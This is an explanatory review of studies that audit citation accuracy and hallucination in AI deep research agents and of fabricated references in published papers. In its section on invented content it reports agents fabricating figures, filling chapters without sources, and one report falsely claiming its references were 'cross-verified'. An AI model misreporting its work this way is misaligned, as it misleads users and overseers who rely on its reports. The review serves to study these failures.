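A working link may lead to a document unrelated to the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example from an audit of biomedical agents. One agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic disease and cited a record in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The figure was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial, but the cited record was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

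Jeong collected 12,553 unsolved research questions and let agents search ten biomedical databases for evidence. The citation audit covers GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the 4,863 record numbers they cited, about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it included records that a busy database had temporarily failed to return. For comparison, Jeong cites a study of mathematical writing in which about 54% of references were fabricated. Agents can copy record numbers from the biomedical databases, which may explain much of the difference.

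For each citation that did exist, a language model acting as judge read the paper's title and abstract and compared them with the claim.

| Model | Citations | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

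Jeong calls the last column "wrong paper," which is a little misleading because the judge decided only whether the paper supported the claim. The 15.9% therefore includes unrelated papers, like the eye study, and papers on the right topic that don't contain the specific finding. The audit doesn't separate the two. The overall figure also mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations.

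Jeong repeated the audit with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, and the share of wrong papers fell to 10.6%. In a sample of 149 citations, a judge that read full papers rejected 16.1%, about the same as before, even though full papers contain many details that abstracts leave out. Human checkers rejected fewer citations than the models did, but they were not medical experts, and their agreement with the model judges was weak to moderate. For these three models, it seems fair to estimate that between a tenth and a sixth of citations are wrong, though a review by medical experts could change this.

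Jeong found a much higher error rate in the model-written "gold" answers used to help draft the grading checklists. Nearly all of the PubMed IDs in them existed, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claims. Jeong used these answers only as background because a benchmark that treated them as correct would penalize an agent for citing better papers.

The same project raises doubts about whether tools help on hard questions. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 answered more than 60% of one harder set without searching. On a subset selected because the three open-weight models had failed it, GPT-5.5 passed 59.6% of questions with tools and 55.6% without, a difference small enough to be chance. But the grading may hide part of the benefit of tools. Each question has a checklist, which can include backing a claim with real evidence, but the grader reads only the answer and the agent's tool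 calls. It can't open a paper that a model cites from memory, so a plausible citation may get the same credit as a correct one.

Deep research products have also had trouble with ordinary medical references. *Deep Research Agents*, a commentary by Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026), summarizes a 2025 study in which Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a review of the dermatology literature. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable, and about 70% were correct in every detail. For Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and Perplexity's agent, 47% to 50% of the references had fake authors or titles.

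This is much worse than the 13.3% of hallucinated URLs that Rao and colleagues found for Gemini's agent, but the two figures measure different things, since a reference can have a working link and an invented author. The dermatology figures also come from a single reviewing task, so they may depend heavily on the topic. When Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's agent produce a table of cancer research, every citation in it was real and accurate.

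Keplinger and colleagues also compared the text with its sources and found that more than half of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation. The agent sometimes misread a study's results or added details that were not in the paper. A reader who checked only whether the references existed would have found that 95% did, but would have missed most of these errors.

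### Does the page support the claim?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC (2026) ran the three checks in sequence on reports from 14 models. They gave each model a web search tool and instructions to write a cited report. They did not test the model developers' own deep research products, which may have further training or checks. A program extracted each link and the sentence or passage it was attached to, then downloaded the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts.

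| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

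For the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks on a link will usually find a real page on the right subject, which makes it easy to miss when the page doesn't support the claim.

Some of the low scores may come from how the program pairs claims with sources. Suppose a report states that the Orrinmouth barrier opened in 1991 and cost £40 million, and cites a newspaper for the date and a budget for the cost. The program checks the whole sentence against each page separately. Neither page supports both facts, so a strict judge would fail both citations, even though the two pages together support the sentence. The program also assigns all the sentences before a citation to that source, although the writer may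 have meant it only for the last one.

The judge was also strict in that it failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, did not mention the fact, or left the judge uncertain. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but did not publish an agreement rate. They list 130 research questions, but every reported success rate is a multiple of 1/30, so each model probably answered only 30. The ranking of models with similar scores is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 77% and 39% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

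Onweller and colleagues also suggest a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited passages and had the lowest accuracy of the closed models, while the more selective Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested the idea more directly by varying how much a model could search.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

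Onweller and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write reports with limits of 2 to 150 tool calls, such as searches. As the limit rose, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still relevant. The researchers conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to combine facts accurately.

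They don't say how many citations are behind each percentage, but the published figures can be used to calculate a minimum. For example, GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two tool calls must be based on at least 14 citations (11 out of 14), because no smaller total gives that percentage.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | Smallest possible count | Claude Opus 4.6: supported | Smallest possible count |
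|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

If the true counts are near these minimums, Claude's decline could be due to chance. Four supported citations out of five are compatible with a true rate from 38% to 96%, and 11 out of 19 with a rate from 36% to 77%. Claude's score did fall fairly steadily across the seven settings, which is some evidence of a real decline. But Claude scored 54.2% in the main test, lower than at any depth in this experiment, so the choice of questions may matter as much as the amount of searching.

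The decline for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss in this way. Even at the smallest counts, its true rate would be between 52% and 92% at two tool calls and between 11% and 24% at 150. However, these ranges treat every citation as independent, and 14 citations could all come from one or two reports. Most of the decline occurred below 10 calls or above 100. Between those points, where most practical research would fall, GPT-5.4's score dropped by only about nine points.

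A second problem is that the judges may have received too little of each page. The judge of relevance received only the first 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't specify whether the judge of factual support received more. If it didn't, it would have marked any claim based on a table halfway through a long PDF as unsupported. The opening of a document usually reveals its topic but not its detailed findings, so this truncation would produce the same combination of high relevance and low support. It could also make support decline with search depth, if agents that search longer open longer documents.

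The reports probably changed too. An agent limited to two tool calls can read very little, so its safest course is to repeat the main point of a page or two. With 150 calls, it can compare figures from many pages, but a sentence that combines three sources is more likely to fail when the judge checks it against each source separately. The experiment doesn't hold the claims constant, so it can't show whether the model makes more mistakes or attempts more difficult sentences. To find out, researchers would need to score the same claims at each depth, with a judge that reads all the sources for a sentence together.

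The result is still a reason not to assume that more searching makes citations more reliable, but it is weaker evidence that information overload is the cause.

An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025), found nearly the opposite pattern. It ran 303 questions through the public websites of several AI search and deep research products. Some questions came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology, and the rest were slanted debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. A language model compared each statement in an answer with the full text of each source. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supported the statement.

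| Product | Citation accuracy | Statements per answer | Citations per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 141.6 | 1.4 |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 52.7 | 0.8 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 30.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 23.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 34.9 | 0.4 |

GPT-5's deep research mode wrote answers four times as long as those from its ordinary search mode, with many more citations, yet its citations were right two and a half times as often. A system can therefore cite heavily and still cite more accurately than a briefer one. This doesn't show that searching more improves citations, because the two modes may also differ in training and instructions. If information overload has a large effect, OpenAI's deep research product apparently avoided much of it.

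Some of the numbers in DeepTRACE may be unreliable. The text gives 40.3% for Gemini but the table gives 50.3%, and the summary's range of 40% to 80% is based on the figure in the text. In the table, 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's deep research answers had no support from any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the audit classed as irrelevant, or if a few unusual answers distorted the averages. Three separate measures for GPT-5's agent are all 87.5%, which may be a copying error.

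### Why the rates differ so widely

Citation support in these audits ranges from 4% for GLM-5.1, which had only 97 citations, to 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode, and some benchmarks report higher rates. According to Rao and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench reported citation accuracy between 78% for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions from the same benchmark, yet their best model reached only 77%. They tested different, newer models, which would not normally do so much worse on similar questions, so much of the gap probably comes from how the auditors counted.

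Audit results depend most on how the judge counts partial support. In Jeong's audit, the cited paper fully supported the claim 37% of the time, or 84% if partial support counts. That range, for the same citations and the same judge, covers nearly all of the variation between the closed models in the PwC audit and between the products in DeepTRACE. A judge that can answer only yes or no has to count partly supported claims as either supported or unsupported. If a page says that a drug helped "many" patients and the report says "most," two reasonable judges could disagree about whether the page supports the claim.

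The audits also differ in how much of each source the judge read. Jeong's main judge read abstracts, Onweller and colleagues' judge may have read only the start of a page, and Venkit and colleagues used the full text. Venkit and colleagues also excluded the roughly 15% of sources that their program could not open. This removes hallucinated URLs along with paywalled pages, so inventing many URLs would barely hurt a product's score on this measure.

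Other scores don't measure the share of supported citations. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, gives seven systems "citation quality" scores between 42.1% and 64.6%. Its 100 tasks are based on real user requests, and each has its own rubric. On average, fewer than five of a rubric's 39 criteria concern citations, and these are mostly about whether the report cites particular primary sources. A report could therefore lose points for citing an accurate news article instead of a company filing. The score is also weighted, so one serious failure can cancel several successes.

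Perplexity's own agent came first in every category of *DRACO*. The company sent tasks back for revision if its agent scored above 90%, which should have put the agent at a disadvantage, but it also chose the tasks and developed the rubrics. The agent scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. It ranked first with all three judges that the company tried, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how often any of them is wrong.

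A system can also score badly because it cites very little. *DREAM* (2026), another benchmark, gave two open-source agents citation scores of 4.78 and 1.03, mainly because they rarely attached a source to a specific claim. One of them, Tongyi Deep Research, ranked second of the three open-source agents on factuality. Its low citation score means that readers can't check its reports, but it doesn't mean that the agent misrepresents its sources 99% of the time.

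An audit that checks only the citations present misses claims that have none. An agent could have perfect citation accuracy by citing two easy facts and leaving forty others without a source. Venkit and colleagues therefore also measured the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported, which was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 53.6% for Gemini's. Readers need this figure as well as citation accuracy to judge how much of a report they would have to take on trust.

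All of these audits depend on language models as judges, and these judges' agreement with people is limited. In DeepTRACE, the judge's decisions had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 examples. In Jeong's audit, two language models agreed with each other much more closely than either did with the human checkers, which may be because both were right or because they made the same mistakes. If a judge with this level of accuracy were used as a grader in training, it would reward some misattributions and punish some good citations, even if it could open the cited page.

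Because audits take months to run and publish, they also describe older models. Rao and colleagues studied reports from 2025, and the newest models in the PwC audit were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jeong tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the research questions but left them out of the citation audit. *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark for professional research, was published in November 2026 and still includes o3 Deep Research. It cautions that comparisons across benchmarks must account for model versions, settings and definitions.

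These percentages are not reliable estimates for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the newer models may not cite more accurately. In the PwC audit, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5 on factual support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

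## Tracing where errors enter the research process

A citation audit compares a finished report with the pages it cites, so it can show that a claim is unsupported but not how the claim entered the report. Suppose a report gives the wrong opening year for the Orrinmouth barrier. The agent may have searched for the wrong barrier, misread a page, or found nothing and supplied a year from memory. All three errors would produce the same sentence, but each would require the developer to fix a different part of the system.

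Agents can also make errors on the way to a correct answer. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 trajectories by running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks on 465 questions. Language models flagged possible errors, and seven experts, who each spent more than 300 hours on the work, checked them. The experts counted a step as an error only if the agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected its answer, so they ignored failed searches and tentative guesses. Even by this standard, 36.9% of the successful runs contained an error.

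### Splitting a run into claims and actions

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, introduced DeepHalluBench, which tests whole trajectories. They treat a run as a loop in which the agent plans, searches and summarizes. A language model splits the plans into single actions, the summaries and final report into single claims, and the user's question into separate requirements. The evaluation then looks for four types of error:

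- Grounding: a claim has no support in the sources, or the agent cites the wrong source for it.
- Noise-induced: the agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- Intent: the agent ignores one of the user's requirements or plans something the user didn't ask for.
- Propagation: the agent plans an action based on an earlier hallucinated claim.

Zhan and colleagues call all four types of error hallucinations, but only grounding errors are unsupported statements presented as fact. An agent that forgets the user wanted full-time jobs makes a different kind of mistake, though it may lead to a false claim later.

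To separate fabrication from misattribution, a program first checks whether the pages cited for a claim support it. If they don't, it searches everything else the agent retrieved. The claim is a misattribution if another retrieved page supports it and a fabrication if none does. For example, the report cited the 1990 budget for the claim that the Orrinmouth barrier halved flood losses. This would be a misattribution if the agent had also opened an insurer's study with that figure, and otherwise a fabrication. A citation audit would treat the two cases alike because it checks only the budget.

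A "fabricated" claim in this sense can be true. If the model correctly remembers a fact from its training and no retrieved page contains it, the program still counts it as fabricated. The program also counts a claim as fabricated if it came from a page that the product didn't display, because Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the trajectories of commercial agents from their web interfaces. But the judging model had instructions to accept claims in ambiguous cases, which lowers the fabrication rates.

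### Six agents on difficult questions

Zhan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to cause errors. They ran two open-source agents on 322 questions from three existing benchmarks, kept the 75 on which those agents hallucinated most, and added 25 questions with no answer. The table shows how six other agents did on the resulting 100 questions. The total is the sum of the two columns before it.

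| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Total | Requirements ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | – |
| Salesforce (open-source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% |

Four of the agents have almost the same total but different mixtures of errors. OpenAI's agent fabricated more than Perplexity's but misattributed less. Small differences between agents may come from mistakes by the claim checker, which was 95.2% accurate on a standard set of general claims and 87.3% accurate on scientific ones. Its error rate may be as large as some of the rates it measures. Because of how the questions were selected, these figures are also a poor estimate of how often the products hallucinate in ordinary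 use.

Lack of access to evidence can't explain the misattributions, because the agent had already retrieved a page that supported the claim and cited a different one.

### Questions with no answer

Of the 100 questions, 50 called for a short answer, but only 25 of those had one. Zhan and colleagues made the other 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, in a solvable question so that nothing fit all the conditions. They checked each of these by hand. The right response to these 25 was to report that no answer existed.

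They ran every question twice and counted it as a success if either run succeeded. They also published how often each agent reported no answer across all 50 questions. The third column below gives estimates, based on those figures, of how often each agent did so on the answerable questions. These estimates could be off by a few questions out of 25.

| Agent | Unanswerable: reported no answer | Answerable: reported no answer | Answerable: correct |
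|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0% | 28% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 16% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Qwen | 72% | 48% | 0% |
| Grok | 8% | 12% | 24% |
| Salesforce | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Gemini never rejected an unanswerable question. Qwen and Salesforce rejected most of them but didn't answer a single answerable question correctly. Salesforce's agent gave up equally often on both kinds, so its 80% on unanswerable questions seems to reflect a general tendency to give up.

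Zhan and colleagues conclude that only the OpenAI and Perplexity agents could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The estimates don't support this for Perplexity, which gave up more often on the answerable ones. For OpenAI, the difference is about seven questions against four, which could easily be chance. Gemini's result may come from how the unanswerable questions were made, since an agent that finds the answer to the original question may overlook the one detail that no longer fits.

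In some runs on short-answer questions, the evaluation found no error until the end, when Salesforce's agent tended to report no answer and the commercial agents often invented one. Kalai and colleagues' argument about rewards for guessing would predict this.

### Errors carried forward

An agent reads its own notes as it works, so it can later treat a guess in an early note as an established fact. Wang and colleagues found that the harmful step was often an early commitment like this, which the agent reused without rechecking it. They also found that errors were relatively rare while the agent was retrieving information and much more common when it chose between candidates or wrote its final answer.

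Zhan and colleagues tried to measure how errors spread by linking each hallucination to earlier ones that implied it or that the agent had built on. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues call this a domino effect.

The figure is less striking than it looks, because the first error in a chain has to come before the others. If two errors occurred at random points in a run, the earlier one would fall in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²), and the percentage would be higher for longer chains. A link also doesn't prove that one error caused another, since a model with a single misconception may state it twice. On the stricter measure, at most 1.8% of any agent's planned actions were based on an earlier hallucination.

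A better test is to correct the early error and see whether the outcome changes. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Cascade* with an agent that had failed 141 of 346 questions about proteins. They replaced false claims in its trajectory with corrections from the literature, left everything earlier unchanged, and had the agent continue from that point. The agent then reached the right answer in 65 of the 141 runs (46.1%).

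This is good evidence that early errors can cause later ones, but 46.1% probably overestimates how often they do. The procedure tried different sets of corrections until one worked or it ran out of attempts, and a model's answer can change between attempts without any correction.

Feng and colleagues also sorted the 110 runs that ended in a wrong answer by type of failure. In 68 of them, the agent had found the right evidence but didn't connect it correctly to the answer, which they call a mapping error. Another 36 involved a false fact, and these were harder to repair. The large number of mapping errors fits the view that combining evidence is difficult in itself.

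### Evidence found first or repeated often

Zhan and colleagues report an "anchor effect", in which agents made less use of what they found later in a run, even when the later pages were more relevant. Some decline is to be expected, because an agent that already has its main facts needs less from later searches. But *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents faced with conflicting sources rely on the early or prominent ones without checking them against the rest. If agents do neglect later evidence, this might help explain why citation support fell when Onweller and colleagues allowed more searching.

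The evidence that agents prefer repeated information is weaker. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by content and looked at the most relevant groups. Agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, and all six agents ignored a larger share of the small groups. However, a group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, which gives larger groups more chances. If an agent used each passage 16% of the time regardless of repetition, it would use at least one passage from a pair about 30% of the time. That gap of about 14 percentage points is larger than the 9-point gap observed, so group size alone could explain the result without any preference for repetition.

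When Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and tested it on 20 questions, the error patterns hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the agent's workflow causes the errors. The same result would also be expected if the patterns came from how the researchers measured errors.

### Following a claim from one agent to another

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. Typically, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher combines the results into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, because each agent usually sees only what the previous one wrote.

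Their method starts with a sentence in the final report whose citations don't support it. A language model checks the sentence against the material that the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator added something or lost a citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. If the sentence matches the material, the method moves back to the agent that wrote it and repeats the check, until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

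In one example, a search tool summarized several pages about the US Space Force's office for operations between Earth and the Moon, and invented a commitment to add tracking data to joint databases. The researcher faithfully repeated the summary's claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator then faithfully repeated what the researcher had reported, so the reader saw an invented commitment with three genuine citations. In another case, a researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service, and the orchestrator turned them into a vague description that was harder to recognize as false.

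Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three leading open-source systems on 20 questions. Among sentences that need a citation, citation recall is the share supported by their cited sources.

| System | Citation recall | Errors assigned to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

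The non-hallucination errors were citation mistakes. An agent might drop a citation, give an incomplete set of citations, or rely on material that never had one. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open-weight model for every role, often attributed invented statistics to real sources.

In a separate sample, 70.8% of the sentences from AI-Q's researcher contained a mistake, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's, so the 84.7% doesn't show that the orchestrator was the least reliable agent. Some of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report. The method would also have missed others, because it traces each error backward and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method would record only the dropped citation.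 The orchestrator therefore probably introduced less than 84.7% of the errors, and hallucinations may account for more than 31%.

The same sample offers some of the best evidence that combining sources is difficult. MS-Agent's searcher, which runs on the very small GPT-5 nano, summarizes one page at a time, and 0.9% of its sentences contained a mistake. Its researcher runs on the larger GPT-5 mini and combines material from several pages. Mistakes appeared in 46.6% of its sentences, and nearly all of them were hallucinations. The judge may have missed some support that was scattered across several inputs. In a check on 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdicts matched human ones 76% of the time. Errors at that rate could inflate the researcher's figure considerably but are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

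### Two simple fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. In the first, they replaced the researcher's notes with the original excerpts from the pages the notes cited. In the second, they added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
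|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points without reducing the quality score. Each version's recall has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance, although a question-by-question comparison might show them more clearly.

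There is stronger evidence that the instruction changed the orchestrator's behavior. Uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation mistakes of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so hallucinations made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The instruction gave the orchestrator no new means of checking a claim, yet it raised recall as much as supplying the original excerpts did. Some citation failures apparently occur because the model has no instruction to avoid them.

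### Invented content in finished reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of failures. The team, at the phone maker OPPO, built FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items, and developed a list of 14 failure categories from about 1,000 reports by various agents.

| Stage | Share of failures | Categories |
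|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | shallow analysis (11.1%), misunderstood request (10.6%), rigid plan (5.6%), narrow analysis (0.9%) |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | too little outside information (16.3%), failure to verify (8.7%), poor integration of sources (2.9%), poor presentation of evidence (2.9%), poor use of evidence (2.3%) |
| Generation | 38.8% | invented content (19.0%), wrong style or format (10.7%), lack of rigor (4.3%), padding (2.5%), poor structure (2.3%) |

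Invented content was the largest category, at 19% of recorded failures. Most of the recorded failures had nothing to do with false statements, so the 19% does not measure how many claims were invented.

Kimi K2, asked to compare three investors, gave one investor's family fund an "audited" annual return of 30.2% over twenty years, although such figures for a private investor are generally not public. Perplexity's agent planned an 11-chapter review of research on corrosion inhibitors, could not access the publication databases it needed, and filled in the chapters anyway. Another report stated that all 24 of its references had been "cross-verified," but several links led to records that did not exist.

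Zhang and colleagues call this "strategic content fabrication," but readers can't tell from a report whether the model had a strategy. They found that invented content tended to occur with poor retrieval, which is consistent with models guessing when a search fails. In the Perplexity case, an honest report would have had to leave out much of what the user requested.

Some of the content labeled as invented may be real. Language models wrote an analysis of each run to help develop the categories. In a published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro lists Obsidian Bases as fabricated software, but it is a real plugin that the makers of the note-taking app Obsidian released in 2025. Gemini was probably judging from memory. The rater-limited explanation describes graders that reward false statements because they can't check them, and here the same weakness led a grader to penalize a true statement.

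### What the trajectories leave out

Tracing errors depends on what a product displays. Grok's interface showed no planning steps, so Zhan and colleagues could not score its plans, and only three of the six agents showed enough to trace how errors spread. Even a detailed display may be incomplete, so if a check is missing from a summarized log like OpenAI's, the agent may have skipped it or the summary may have left it out.

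Errors in long trajectories are also hard to locate. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to find the step responsible for a wrong answer. The human annotators initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time, and the best of 13 models found it 41.1% of the time. These were difficult cases, because Liu and colleagues had removed runs on which four model judges agreed. Most runs were short, averaging 7.6 steps, but GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. The deep research runs that Zhan and colleagues checked by hand were much longer, with about 155 actions and 286 claims each.

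Even a perfect trace might show that the orchestrator added a statistic that no page contained, but it would not explain why. The model could have partly recalled the number from pretraining, or learned in post-training that reports with precise figures score well. Testing the second possibility requires retraining the model with a different reward and checking whether it still invents the number.

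## False references in published reports, papers and court filings

Journals, consulting firms and lawyers have all put out documents that cite nonexistent works. In each case, at least one person who could have looked up the reference failed to catch it. These cases are good evidence about human checking but poor evidence about research agents, because a published document doesn't include a log of the model's steps, and there is usually no record of which model the writer used or whether it could search the web.

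### Fabricated references in medical papers

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, reports an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that appeared between January 2023 and February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the matching method. A program used the identifier that a paper gave for each reference to fetch a record, then compared the record with the title and other details in the paper. If the two differed and a series of filters did not explain the mismatch, the program searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference found in any of them had the wrong identifier, and the program classed a reference found in none as fabricated.

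The program checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, or about one in 24,000. The flagged references appeared in 2,810 papers, 91% of which had only one or two. The program's precision was 91%, so several hundred of the 4,046 may be real works.

The share of papers with fabricated references is low but rising quickly. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The 2026 figure is higher than the number of affected papers, about 36 per 10,000, because each affected paper had about 1.6 fabricated references on average.

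Topaz and colleagues say that deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals the archive indexes, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may have contributed to the rise alongside language models. In one surgical journal, the same two authors published 11 papers in 2025 with 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. These causes overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot.

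Peer reviewers evidently miss these references, and publishers have been slow to act on them. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. That leaves about 45 papers on which they had acted. Reference checking was already weak before chatbots. Topaz and colleagues cite reviews that found errors of some kind in about a quarter of references in medical journals.

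### A much larger estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered four large repositories in 2025. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not match to a known work, and based the estimate on how much that share had risen since before ChatGPT. They did not determine whether any particular reference was hallucinated.

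Zhao and colleagues started with 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and clean up titles that the software had extracted badly. A second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar lookup found some of the rest. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. They treat that earlier level as ordinary error, from causes such as garbled titles or obscure journals, and count everything above it as hallucination.

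| Repository | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data stop in August, and the annual total assumes the trend continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues analyzed a 10% sample of papers. "Roughly 150,000" would reflect the estimate's precision better than 146,932.

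For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in one month, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. Even at the higher rate of late 2025, the method Topaz and colleagues used would have found only about 340 a month, less than a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

Missing identifiers may explain part of the gap. The Lancet audit checked 97.1 million of its 126 million references, using a method that needs an identifier to look up. A work that doesn't exist has no genuine identifier, so many invented references may have been among the 29 million left out. Zhao and colleagues' method would catch those, but it would also count real references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons, such as a growing habit of citing very new or informal work. It also counts a real paper as nonexistent if a chatbot has reworded the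 title beyond recognition.

Some evidence suggests that AI accounts for much of the excess. arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (correlation 0.44). Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, partly because they forgive spelling and formatting mistakes. They also accept a title if several papers cite it, so an invented reference copied from paper to paper can pass as real. The Lancet count is a safer minimum, but it probably misses most false references.

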